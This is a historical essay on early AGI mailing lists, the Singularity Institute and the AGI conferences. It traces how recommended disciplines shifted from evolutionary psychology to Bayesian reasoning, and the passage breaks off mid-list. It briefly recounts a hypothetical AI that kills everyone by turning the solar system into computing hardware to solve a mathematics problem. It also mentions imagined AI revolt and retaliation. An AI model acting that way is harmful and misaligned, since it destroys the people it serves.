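# The disciplines early AGI thinkers expected to matter, and the ones that did

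## The people, the mailing lists, and four ways a discipline can matter

Between about 1999 and 2010, perhaps a few hundred people, most of them on mailing lists, argued about what someone would need to know to build a machine with general intelligence. Early on, they advised one another to learn cognitive science and evolutionary psychology (the study of the mind as a set of adaptations to ancestral conditions). Later they emphasized physics and Bayesian reasoning (treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them on evidence by Bayes' theorem), and by about 2010, mathematical logic.

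The AI systems of the 2020s came out of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Anyone can now compare the old advice with what the builders used. The comparison is also useful for AI safety research, because the people who plan it are still guessing which knowledge it will need, and much is known about how the older guess turned out.

### The vocabulary, then and now

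Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can. The phrase spread through the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, whose editors, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), used it more loosely. They meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve kinds of problem they knew nothing about when they were built. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", programs for a single task such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases, and admitted that "general intelligence" had no exact definition. The book's working title was "Real AI", which Ben Goertzel thought too provocative. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls emailing friends for alternatives and says that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with the phrase around 2002. Goertzel learned some years later that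 a Maryland researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used it in a 1997 article.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 19 when he opened his first mailing list on these subjects, wrote about *seed AI*, a first program, designed by people, that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Each version would be a better programmer than the last, so each improvement would make further improvements easier. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice from about April 2001, he described it as AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". If people write only the first version, they have to understand intelligence well enough to put the essentials in by hand, so they turn to whatever field is supposed to explain how minds work. In the same notice, Yudkowsky described *Friendly AI* as "goal architectures for benevolence". This was the 2000s name for AI whose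 goals are reliably good for people, and for research towards it.

Deep learning instead trains a *neural network*, a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total, and passes the result on. The weights start out more or less random, and *gradient descent* improves them. On each round, the training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size. After enough rounds on enough data, the network may be able to recognise faces or continue a paragraph without anyone having told it how.

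*Alignment* is today's term for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It includes many of the same problems as Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky expected to design a mind's goals, whereas alignment researchers mostly work with networks whose goals (if that is the right word) come from training.

### From Extropians to SL4

Extropians was the oldest of the mailing lists, dating from 1991 according to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997). It belonged to the Extropy Institute, a group for people who wanted technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other human constraints, whose president was the philosopher Max More. AI was one interest among many, including life extension, electronic money and the abolition of income tax. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a page announcing a new interface to the archive, reproduces Wikipedia's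 list of members who were or became well known, including Marvin Minsky (a founder of academic AI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Traffic was sometimes light, and the figures in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, which Wilson (1994) forwarded to another list, add up to 24 messages from 21 people in one slow spell around the end of May 1994.

In April 1999 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he did so because the Extropians list had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He vetted every applicant, but would relax his standards for millionaires because he thought the movement lacked money more than intelligence.

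SL4 followed, with its first email sent on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the most startling level on a scale Yudkowsky used for ideas about future technology. A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that AGI was the big topic there, and that people argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. The list had around 200 readers in September 2002, according to an estimate in its posting rules. According to SL4's chat page, its chat room always had a dozen or more people in it, many of whom were also regulars in the Extropy Institute's room.

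Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 (the date given in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The nonprofit took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Its early stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it meant to build the seed AI itself. So when Yudkowsky wrote about what a seed AI programmer should know, he was describing a job he hoped to fill. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality.

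### The AGI researchers

Goertzel's circle overlapped with Yudkowsky's but was closer to the universities. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he took his doctorate in mathematics because the AI in computer science departments had little to do with what he wanted to build. Goertzel recalls starting the AGI mailing list in 2004. The field was small enough that one poster there set out to list every "serious AGI project" on the planet and asked readers for additions (excerpted in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*).

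The book took three years to produce and appeared in 2007, with chapters by the editors, Pei Wang, Peter Voss, Hugo de Garis, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. It opens with a remark Minsky made in 2000: "Only a small community has concentrated on general intelligence." Goertzel and Pennachin hoped for readers in philosophy, neuroscience, linguistics, psychology, biology and even anthropology, because they thought AGI needed a wider range of perspectives than narrow AI did.

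A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, had come first, in May 2006. Goertzel invited researchers from his network, which he called "fairly small at that point", and his collaborator Bruce Klein handled the logistics. Attendance was free, and the two men paid the costs themselves, mostly with Klein's money. Goertzel came away convinced that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations.

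The first full conference, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, had named a programme committee of forty, mostly from universities but also from IBM, Intel and smaller firms, and had invited cognitive scientists, psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers as well as engineers. The blog post *taking ai to next level* (2008), which appears to be a repost of the organisers' press release, gives a figure of 100 researchers, most of them with doctorates. The online contents page, AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers*, lists 32 full papers, nine position statements and nine workshop papers, a total of fifty, although its heading reads "49 Accepted". Goertzel (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, reports 67 submissions to the second conference, held in Arlington, Virginia, in March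 2009. The organisers accepted 33 of these as full papers and, it seems, 13 more as position papers. The AGI-09 call for papers had capped attendance at 150.

The two circles also had formal ties. Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, and in 2008 a grant from the institute helped found OpenCog, his open-source AGI project.

### Four tests for a discipline

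Suppose a poster in 2001 urged everyone to study psychology. Whether that was good advice depends on what it means for a discipline to matter, and there are at least four things it could mean:

- The discipline is a source of ideas. Somebody took a concept or method from it, and that concept ended up in working systems.
- It is part of people's training. Those who did the work had degrees or long experience in it.
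- It is a skill in daily use. People doing the work now would get stuck without it.
- It supplies cited literature. Researchers refer to its papers in their own.

Citations are the easiest to count but probably the weakest evidence, because authors often cite work they could have done without. Training is nearly as easy to look up, but if a laboratory employs many physicists, that may only show that employers like to hire them. Daily use comes closest to what a student choosing courses wants to know, but it is hard to observe from outside. Ideas are hard to trace, since two fields can arrive at the same method separately and the inventors may not remember where they got it.

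Backpropagation shows that a discipline can matter a lot in some of these ways and very little in others. The procedure calculates the slopes for gradient descent. It starts from the error at the output and goes back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Psychologists helped to develop it. Of the three people who wrote the best-known paper on it, published in 1986, David Rumelhart was a psychologist and Geoffrey Hinton had taken his first degree in experimental psychology. Judged by ideas and by training, psychology mattered a good deal. Yet an engineer today runs backpropagation with a single line of code and can go a whole career without opening a psychology book. Citations are hard to interpret here, because an engineer who cites the 1986 paper is citing psychologists for a piece of calculus. Studying psychology could have been worthwhile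 for an inventor in 1980 but a poor use of time for an engineer in 2020.

### What the archive leaves out

A mailing list preserves the views of people who post. When Wilson forwarded the 1994 figures, he joked that Extropians had gone quiet since one member left. Goertzel wrote or co-wrote five of the fifty papers at AGI-08 and co-edited the proceedings. Yudkowsky started two of the lists, wrote the charter for one and co-founded the institute. We don't know what most of SL4's 200 or so readers thought a programmer should learn, and a claim about what "early AGI thinkers" recommended will often rest on two or three of them.

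Some of the gaps are deliberate. Yudkowsky asked members of the Singularitarian list to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential and not to quote it. Other discussion moved to chat rooms, which an email archive doesn't capture. Less has been lost by accident than people once feared. In 1999 Yudkowsky was horrified by a report that the early Extropians archive was gone, but More told him in *Re: Nextropians* to relax, because More himself had practically all of it. The SL4 archive also survives, though probably few people have read it all. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) offered to pay for a single readable file, and a volunteer combined the messages into a 128-megabyte page that crashed his browser. Generalisations about the whole list therefore come from samples, mostly threads that somebody later thought worth linking to.

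Dates and memories also need checking. In his account of the term AGI, Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and the second conference to 2010. The correct years are 2007 and 2009, so his date for the AGI list may also be off by a year or more. Timelines gives 11 March 1999 as the start of the Singularitarian list. That date comes from the list's charter, which has "Sunday, March 11th". But 11 March was a Thursday, and Yudkowsky's email containing the charter announced the launch for 11 April, which was a Sunday.

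The more serious difficulty in studying this advice is that these writers kept it on web pages and changed it as they changed their minds. Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000 and had marked large parts of it obsolete by 1 September. His main design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", appeared in 1998 and went through at least two more versions in 2000. The surviving reading lists have a similar history, so a copy may show what its author believed at the last edit but not what he told people at first.

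Advice on how to think is also different from a prediction about what will work. Someone who says "learn Bayes' theorem, or you will fool yourself" has not forecast that the first AGI will have Bayes' theorem in its code, and the success of some other method does not prove them wrong. The lists also contain technical forecasts, which can fail. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, wrote that he needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers and a new programming language to write the AI in. The institute launched such a language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. The hardware part of the forecast has proved much more accurate.

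Three years later he and Goertzel disagreed on SL4 about what a young AI would master first. Yudkowsky expected its grasp of source code to be well ahead of its grasp of human language, because a program has direct access to code and can easily experiment on it. Goertzel (2002), in *RE: Seed AI*, expected the reverse, arguing that programming takes long chains of difficult inference and that people learn it largely by reading other people's programs. Goertzel came closer, since language models wrote fluent English some years before AI agents could rework a large program, and they learned to code in good part from code that people had written.

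## 1999 to 2005: evolutionary psychology and cognitive science for the seed AI programmer

### From an open-source industry to a small team

In Yudkowsky's first plan for self-improving AI, most of the work was programming. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he aimed for a seed AI by 2010, and ideally by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would otherwise come first. He thought a real mind would take a huge amount of original, brilliant coding, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. He believed AI researchers had expected simple principles to be enough because their early computers were so weak that only simple theories of the mind offered any hope of success. Since no single project could pay for all the coding, he planned for volunteers to write an open-source core called Aicore, as they had written Linux, and for companies to build products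 on it.

The plan also included cognitive science (the study of how minds process information). Aicore would consist of modules for particular domains. Each module would represent the things in its domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how they serve a goal, and invent new designs. Above all, Yudkowsky wanted a module for source code. He called it a "codic cortex", by analogy with the brain's visual cortex, and compared human programmers, who lack one, to blind people painting a picture one pixel at a time. In the last stage, an AI called Elisson, programmers would use whatever cognitive science existed by then to try to copy "every useful detail of human thought".

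In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced a second version of his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", declaring that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now thought a small private team might be able to write a seed AI, and kept the open-source industry only as a fallback. The team members would presumably have to understand the theory themselves, so what they had studied mattered more. In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute estimated that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, and maybe 97 per cent, was cognitive science.

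### The argument for evolutionary psychology

The fullest version of the theory is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007. He started from the premise that intelligence has many interdependent parts. A body that loses its heart stops working altogether, and he thought the mind was similar, so an AI project that built one part well and left out the others would achieve very little.

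His explanation of why minds are built this way came from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Evolution has no foresight, so a gene spreads only if it is useful straight away, and a gene for one piece of a complicated organ is useful only if most individuals already have the other pieces. Complicated inherited machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species. Suppose an eye needed five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene were independently present in 20% of the population, only 1 in 3,125 individuals (0.2⁵) would have all five, and about two-thirds would carry some parts of an eye that didn't work. If each were present in 99%, about 95% would have all five.

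This affects which parts of psychology are worth reading for an AI designer. Research on why some people are smarter than others is about what Yudkowsky called a "surface froth" of variation. The designer needs to understand the machinery that every human has and an amoeba lacks.

People can't find most of that machinery by looking inward. They can remember a birthday party, but not their hippocampus storing the memory. Programmers who copy what they notice in their own thinking will therefore copy only the top layer. Yudkowsky's example was the semantic network, a diagram of words joined by labelled links, which AI researchers had long used to represent knowledge. He called semantic networks "poisonous to AI research". A project could add one without building anything to form memories or hold mental images.

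Yudkowsky used the term "physics envy" for the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence, as one equation in physics explains many phenomena. (Within a few years he was recommending physics for a different purpose, as a standard of clear thinking.) He thought AI researchers had spent most of the field's first fifty years on this search, and that it had made the field wasteful. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb, had done well at games and circuit design, and Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI. Yet almost nobody had reused its methods. He suspected that researchers saw it as a failed theory rather than a useful tool, although he admitted that the code was closed and that nobody could quickly rebuild such a complex program.

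### Human motives in machines

A designer who ignores evolution can also make the opposite mistake and give a machine too much human psychology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) begins with the stories people tell about AI. Some people imagine AIs as enemies who might revolt, others as allies who might betray them, and others as comrades whose affection might not last. Yudkowsky traces all three views to social instincts that evolved in humans.

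He gave most of a chapter to particular instincts, with headings such as "Reinventing Retaliation" and "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". People who are hit want to hit back before they work out whether it will do any good, presumably because their ancestors did better if others knew they would retaliate. A designed mind has no such ancestors, so it would retaliate only if somebody built in the urge or if it worked out that retaliation served one of its goals. He explained self-serving beliefs in a similar way. In a social species whose members try to deceive one another and are often caught, someone who sincerely believes a flattering story about himself is more convincing than a liar. Someone who knows where these traits come from won't expect to find them in every possible mind, or waste effort on preventing AIs from revolting as slaves might.

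On the other hand, the designer can't assume that kindness will appear by itself. Yudkowsky considered an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, and kills everyone by turning the solar system into computing hardware for the task. The example is alarming because everyone who hears it knows at once that a friendly AI wouldn't do this. He concluded that people make such judgements with complicated mental machinery, and that an AI that fully understood that machinery might not need a list of rules.

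He also recommended evolutionary psychology to managers. An open-source project needs leaders who don't cling to control, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he suggested that an "adept of evolutionary psychology" could recognise the emotions that make leaders domineering and refuse to act on them. He thought this was too much to ask of a large group but reasonable to ask of a few Singularitarians. He offered only his own observation as evidence.

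The subject later became something of a competence check. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky recalls mentioning evolutionary psychology over lunch to a man who was trying to build AGI, and discovering that the man was a creationist. The conversation made him realize that nobody had to pass any test before starting an AGI project.

### How far the argument reaches

Most of the argument is about human beings, and Yudkowsky knew it didn't automatically apply to machines. Unlike evolution, a designer can plan ahead and change several parts at once. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and expected AI to develop in a different order. Human ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence, whereas an AI would probably start out as a complete but "imbecilic" mind and then improve.

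Still, he thought designers were more likely to leave out something essential than to copy too much. One of his examples was early AI, which ignored the senses and failed. He pointed out that early AI also couldn't walk on two legs, so its failure alone doesn't show that the senses matter. The argument works only with a specific account of what the senses do for thinking.

I think the crux is where a mind's complexity has to come from.

 

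The eye calculation implies that nearly everyone has the genes for any complicated machinery that people inherit, but it doesn't show how much of an adult's ability is inherited and how much is learned. Yudkowsky thought a large share was inherited. He followed Tooby and Cosmides in rejecting what they called the Standard Social Science Model, roughly the view that the mind starts out almost blank and culture fills it in. If a machine can learn most of what people inherit, a simple learning procedure could produce much of what he expected designers to build.

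Yudkowsky granted that neural networks could learn any problem on which small changes bring steady improvement, given enough computing power. But he warned, "Genericity is not the same as generality," and thought of the networks as stand-alone tools that might support the early stages of a larger system.

Deep learning has shown that he was wrong to think people would have to design the complexity of intelligence. Large language models get most of their abilities from a fairly simple training procedure and large amounts of text and computing power, and the early ones had no senses. He may well have been right that intelligence is complex, since the trained networks are extremely complicated inside.

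His warning about human motives doesn't depend on any of this and has probably held up better. But it needs adjusting for a model trained on human writing, which contains many examples of selfishness and revenge that the model could imitate.

### Five levels of organization

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky divided the mind into code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, with each level built out of the one below. He had already described how a team might construct the upper levels, in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), a post to SL4 about an earlier version of the theory. Cognitive science had more to offer at some levels than at others:

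- Code is the bottom level, the counterpart of neurons in a brain. Cognitive science had little to supply here. Yudkowsky compared knowing that neurons produce intelligence to knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms, which doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them.
- Sensory modalities are systems such as vision, which organise raw input and which people also use for thinking. Here neuroscience could show a designer what not to throw away. A brain area for recognising faces sounds like something an AI could do without, but evidence from brain damage suggested that the same area helps people to acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.
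- Concepts capture what experiences have in common. The relevant research is on how people form categories, often by comparing new things with a typical example, or prototype. One early milestone was a hand-written symbol for "three billiard balls", which the AI would apply by retrieving a remembered example and matching the balls one to one. Later the team would delete the symbol, put the AI in a simple world where it was useful, and see whether the AI formed it again.
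- Thoughts are structures of concepts. The team would "choreograph" the first one, deciding in advance what the thought should be and then debugging the general machinery until it ran. Eventually the AI would combine concepts as freely as people combine words in grammatical sentences.
- Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts, in which each thought changes the mental imagery and may set off another. This is the part of thinking that people can observe in themselves, so it's also where they are most tempted to stop looking.

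Yudkowsky also distinguished four levels of connection between a mental model and the world. A model can match sensory input, predict later input, help its owner choose between actions, or let its owner work backwards from a desired result to the actions that would produce it. An animal might register that it is raining, expect rain when the sky darkens, or stay in its burrow because rain is coming. A person who wants to keep grain dry and works out that this requires a roof is using the fourth level.

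Yudkowsky's first milestones were modest. He guessed that an AI with real sequences of thoughts, assembled from ready-made structures, could learn tic-tac-toe. He expected that getting an AI to form the concept "number" for itself would be extremely difficult. Once the AI could rewrite itself in machine code, he thought, the remaining work would look "more like teaching and less like programming". He admitted leaving out memory, the senses and much else. The institute never built the design, so nobody knows whether the levels would have fitted together as he hoped.

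A disagreement with Goertzel in June 2002 shows why Yudkowsky wanted so much theory before anyone started building an AI. Goertzel expected an AI to pick up patterns of thought by working with people. He argued that mathematicians learn which strategies suit which problems largely by reading other people's proofs, since textbooks rarely spell this out, and that a machine could learn the same way. Yudkowsky asked what algorithm would do this learning, and said that if Goertzel didn't know in advance how it would work, "I predict that nothing will happen." Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed idea and pointed to the general learning mechanisms in Novamente, his own AI system.

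The question was fair, because "it will learn by interacting" has often been a way of avoiding the problem. But answering it took much less understanding than Yudkowsky required. Language models have learned many strategies for proofs and programs from human examples, and the people who trained them could not have said beforehand how a network would represent any particular one.

### What Flare was for

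Flare, the institute's programming language, was meant to make it easier for an AI to work on its own code. In most languages a program is plain text. In LISP, the traditional language of AI research, it is a set of lists. The meaning of an item in a list often depends on its position, so adding one can change the meaning of others. Flare would store programs and data in XML, a format in which every item has a label and can contain other items. A programmer or another program could then attach a note to any piece of code without affecting the rest.

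The institute's *Goals of Flare* describes what an AI could do with such notes. One might mark a function as changing nothing outside itself, and another might contain a set of tests. The AI could alter the function, check that it still changed nothing outside itself, run the tests and compare the results with the old version's. AI researchers could begin without first becoming experts on compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine).

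Yudkowsky justified Flare partly with psychology. In 2001 he told a sceptic that the language drew on knowledge of how the human mind attaches notes to things, just as object-oriented programming drew on a theory of how the mind deals with objects. Samantha Atkins, another member of the Extropians list, objected to basing a language for something as demanding as AI on a format "designed for portable data representation", and could hardly think of a more crippled way to do it.

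The institute didn't expect the Flare language to supply any intelligence. "The AI doesn't take its shape from Flare," Yudkowsky wrote on SL4. The programmer Dmitriy Myshkin led the project and, according to the institute's project overview, hoped to write the first line of code in late August 2001. If Flare wasn't ready when work on the AI began, the team would imitate it in Python.

The idea of an AI that edits a program and checks the result against tests was good, and coding agents now do this all the time. However, they use Python, Rust and other ordinary languages, and mostly edit the code as plain text.

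### True Hackers and AI doctorates

By 2003 the institute had given up on Flare, and Yudkowsky expected to write the AI in Java. He mentioned this in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a page for people who hoped to join the team. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (Kaufman, 2017) quotes several passages from it. Yudkowsky wrote that some of the work could be separated from the deep problems of AI and done by any decent "True Hacker". For these jobs he wanted programming ability, experience and reliable output. He thought some basic cognitive science might also be very helpful, but he didn't list it as the main requirement. There might be only "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", and he warned applicants to expect tough competition.

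Yudkowsky was tempted to call an AI doctorate "negatively useful", but wouldn't permanently disqualify anyone for a mistake of their "reckless youth". This is partly a joke, and he himself never attended college, as Horgan notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. But it follows from his belief that AI had spent fifty years looking for a single key to intelligence. If so, a doctorate meant several years of training in that search, and a gifted programmer with no training in AI would at least have less to unlearn. Goertzel had chosen mathematics over AI for a related reason.

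Talent without training isn't enough to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, which is the weak point of this approach. Yudkowsky relied on his own theory for that. When the theory didn't lead to a working system, the hackers would have lacked the training to choose another approach, while some of the academics he dismissed were still working on neural networks.

Yudkowsky told readers that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away", though he also believed it was true. Fourteen years later, a machine learning researcher told Kaufman that a crank had clearly written it, and had a similarly low opinion of *Levels of Organization*. Kaufman said he had at first taken the page for a parody. He asked whether Yudkowsky now retracted it, or saw it as a scientist might see an old paper whose conclusions no longer looked great because science had moved on. Yudkowsky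 skimmed the page and said it was more like the old paper.

### One mad genius or many engineers

All of this assumed that a few exceptional people could do the job. In September 2005, members of a smaller mailing list called seedaiwannabees debated that assumption in a thread about AI design that Chris Paget had started. Michael Wilson, a British programmer who had led commercial software teams, doubted that a large team would be much use. But he thought that even a genius would have to build on earlier research and pay close attention to how other people, "geniuses and fools alike", had failed.

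But Wilson thought the design itself had to come from one person. A software engineer he respected had told him that "really innovative software is almost always the product of a single mad genius". AGI was very hard to understand and even harder to explain, and it didn't divide neatly into modules that people could build while ignoring one another's work. He had tried to design an AGI collaboratively and found that this didn't work for anything complicated, at least while the field was so young. It would not surprise him if the first AGI came from "one mad genius" architect, perhaps with a team who followed instructions and designed the less central systems.

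Justin Corwin disagreed, and copied the passage to SL4 so that more people could join in. In *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees* (2005), he called the lone revolutionary "a theory without any evidence". He couldn't think of anyone who had supplied both the new ideas and the complex final design for an important part of the modern world. He thought one person was especially unlikely to do both in software, because even a program designed by one person behaves in ways its designer didn't expect.

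He admitted that his main example, Google, was a loaded one. It looked like a simple, clever idea by two graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. But they hadn't designed the clusters of cheap computers it ran on. They also hadn't designed the Google File System, which spreads enormous files over many machines, or MapReduce, which splits a calculation into pieces, runs them on different machines and combines the results. The founders might have seen the need for these systems and even helped to specify them, but the systems determined how quickly Google could answer searches and how large it could grow, and they shaped the company in ways the founders hadn't planned.

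Corwin accepted that AI was more tightly integrated than most software, and he didn't want a Microsoft-sized department or a whole research centre. But he thought several people would have to do significant work on the core, partly to save time but also because one person makes conceptual mistakes, gets stuck on a favourite theory, avoids the boring problems or runs out of ideas. He wrote that AI would need "a culture" to support it, though he left open how big that culture should be.

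In 1999 Yudkowsky would have agreed with much of this, since his plan for an open-source industry rested on the belief that no single project could write a mind. By 2003 he was closer to Wilson's view. Corwin's side has held up much better since. Large teams built the leading AI models, and running one calculation across thousands of machines proved as important to that work as it was to Google's search engine. Jeff Dean, who wrote MapReduce with Sanjay Ghemawat, later helped found Google Brain, the company's deep learning group.

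Wilson's point about modules was reasonable for the AI designs he knew, in which every part depended on a theory the designer could barely explain. Training a neural network is easier to divide up, because one group can keep the chips running while another prepares the data, and neither has to wait for a theory of how minds work.

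## 2003 to 2009: Bayesian reasoning and physics as standards of thought

In 2002 Yudkowsky was still warning AI researchers against physics envy. Soon afterwards he decided that intelligence did have mathematical laws, and that an AI builder should understand them as exactly as a good physicist understands physics. He hadn't gone back to looking for one simple algorithm, so his view had changed less than it might seem. The laws of thermodynamics apply to every engine but don't specify how to build one, and he came to think that probability theory applied to minds in much the same way.

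### The mammogram problem

Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, which first appeared in 2003, introduced readers to the subject with a medical puzzle. In the puzzle, 1% of forty-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. Readers were asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

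Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. In total, about 1,030 women test positive, so the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer is 80/1,030, or about 7.8%.

Bayes' theorem does the same calculation for any hypothesis A and any observation X:

P(A|X) = P(X|A) P(A) / [P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)]

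Here P(A|X) means the probability of A given X, and ¬A means that A is false. With the numbers for mammograms, this is (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99), which again comes to about 7.8%. The 1% is called the prior probability and the 7.8% the posterior.

Yudkowsky cited studies in which only about 15% of doctors got this right. Most guessed between 70% and 80%, apparently because they confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. When researchers described the problem in numbers of women rather than percentages, 46% of doctors got it right.

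Further evidence is easier to handle when probabilities are written as odds. A woman with a 1% chance of having cancer has odds of 1 to 99. Suppose she tests positive on three independent tests, and the results are 25/3, 18 and 7/2 times as likely if she has cancer as if she doesn't. Multiplying her starting odds by all three numbers gives 525 to 99, or a probability of 84%. The physicist E. T. Jaynes suggested using logarithms, so that people could add up evidence in decibels, the unit engineers use for loudness. Her odds start at about −20 decibels, the tests add about 9, 13 and 5, and the total is about 7.

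Yudkowsky thought Bayes' theorem also explained how science works. If a theory gives an observation a chance of one in a million, and the alternatives give it one in a hundred, then making the observation shifts the odds against the theory by a factor of 10,000. A successful prediction usually shifts the odds much less, because rival theories may have predicted the same thing. The philosopher Karl Popper had taught that experiments can refute theories but never confirm them. Yudkowsky thought Popper was right that refutations are usually stronger evidence, but wrong that successful predictions provide none.

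### From a tool to a law

At first, Yudkowsky had regarded all this as obvious. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he recalls a puzzle in which a mathematician mentions that she has two children, at least one a boy, and the problem is to find the chance that both are boys. If someone had asked her whether she had at least one boy, the answer would be 1/3, since boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy are equally likely. But she volunteered the information, and a mother with one of each would be as likely to mention her girl. Mixed families are twice as common as families with two boys, but only half of the mothers in mixed families would mention the boy, so the answer is 1/2.

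Someone told Yudkowsky that this was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians would say 1/3 because they refuse to guess what the mathematician might have said. He replied that they were guessing anyway, by assuming she was certain to mention a boy. He was astonished that there could be any kind of statistics other than Bayesian. Even so, he treated Bayes' theorem as one neat tool among many, because in 2001 he was still collecting techniques for an AI to use.

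Jaynes's book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* changed Yudkowsky's mind about his plans for Friendly AI. Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways, show that every legitimate method gave the same answer, and then find the exact step where someone with a different answer had gone wrong. Comparing this with his own work, Yudkowsky realized that when he said he couldn't see why a design would fail, he was only reporting his ignorance. He adopted a rule from one of Ursula Le Guin's fantasy novels, to do only what you must do and can't do in any other way. None of his old theories came close to meeting this standard, so he threw them out and began studying probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to a mind that can reason about and rewrite itself.

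He made a much broader claim in an essay called "Searching for Bayes-Structure", published on 28 February 2008 according to *[SEQ RERUN] Searching for Bayes-Structure*, a later notice on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of these essays. He argued that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something at least roughly Bayesian. The argument goes like this:

1. A mind that knows about something shares *mutual information* with it, meaning that the state of one tells you something about the state of the other. With 10 bits of it, the mind might have narrowed 1,024 equally likely possibilities down to one.
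2. Information of this kind has a physical value. If you know which half of a box a single gas molecule is in, you can in principle use that knowledge to turn heat into work, up to kT ln 2 for that one bit (k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature).
3. A mind that gained such knowledge without interacting with the world would therefore break the second law of thermodynamics, like a machine that runs without fuel.
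4. So a mind that starts with no information about something and later has 10 bits must have met evidence in between. It must also have changed its beliefs, at least some of the time, in the direction that Bayes' theorem prescribes.

Any step in its thinking that helps it find the truth must contribute to this process, even if the contribution is hard to see, and any step that doesn't contribute is wasted.

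The physics establishes that a mind needs evidence, but little about how the mind should work. Yudkowsky later told Horgan that each operation at a synapse gives off about a million times the theoretical minimum of heat, so the brain is far from the limit. The last step is also nearly true by definition, since Bayes' theorem determines the "right direction" for a belief to move. Yudkowsky warned that someone who calls a process Bayesian but can't trace the probabilities through it has learned only a password.

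### What readers said about it

Readers argued about these essays in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published them. One complained that you can express anything in Bayesian terms, just as you can write anything in the programming language C, and that this tells you nothing about the universe. Another replied that a C program can print that 2 + 2 = 5, but nobody could write a Bayesian program that takes in the right data and produces garbage. Yudkowsky corrected his defender, saying that a bad prior is enough to produce such a program. If the prior gives a high enough probability to the sun not rising, the program will still predict darkness after any number of sunrises. He said that Bayesian structure is necessary for finding the truth but not sufficient.

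Another reader, Silas, thought he had a counterexample. Evolution weeds out animals with badly wrong beliefs, so a brain might grow with true beliefs already in it and never do any inference. Others answered that natural selection can be described as a Bayesian process, with gene frequencies as probabilities and fitness as evidence. That answer probably saves the claim, but it also shows that the claim rules out little, because if natural selection counts as Bayesian, it would be hard to exclude a neural network that learns by gradient descent.

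In the comments on *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, a reader named Will raised a more practical objection, asking what the point of being optimal is if you starve while working out the most nutritious thing to eat. The reply was that nobody has to run the ideal procedure, but someone who understands it has a better chance of finding an approximation that finishes in a reasonable time.

### Bayesian builders and Bayesian machines

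People often run together two different claims about Bayes and AI:

1. The people who build AI should reason as Bayesians.
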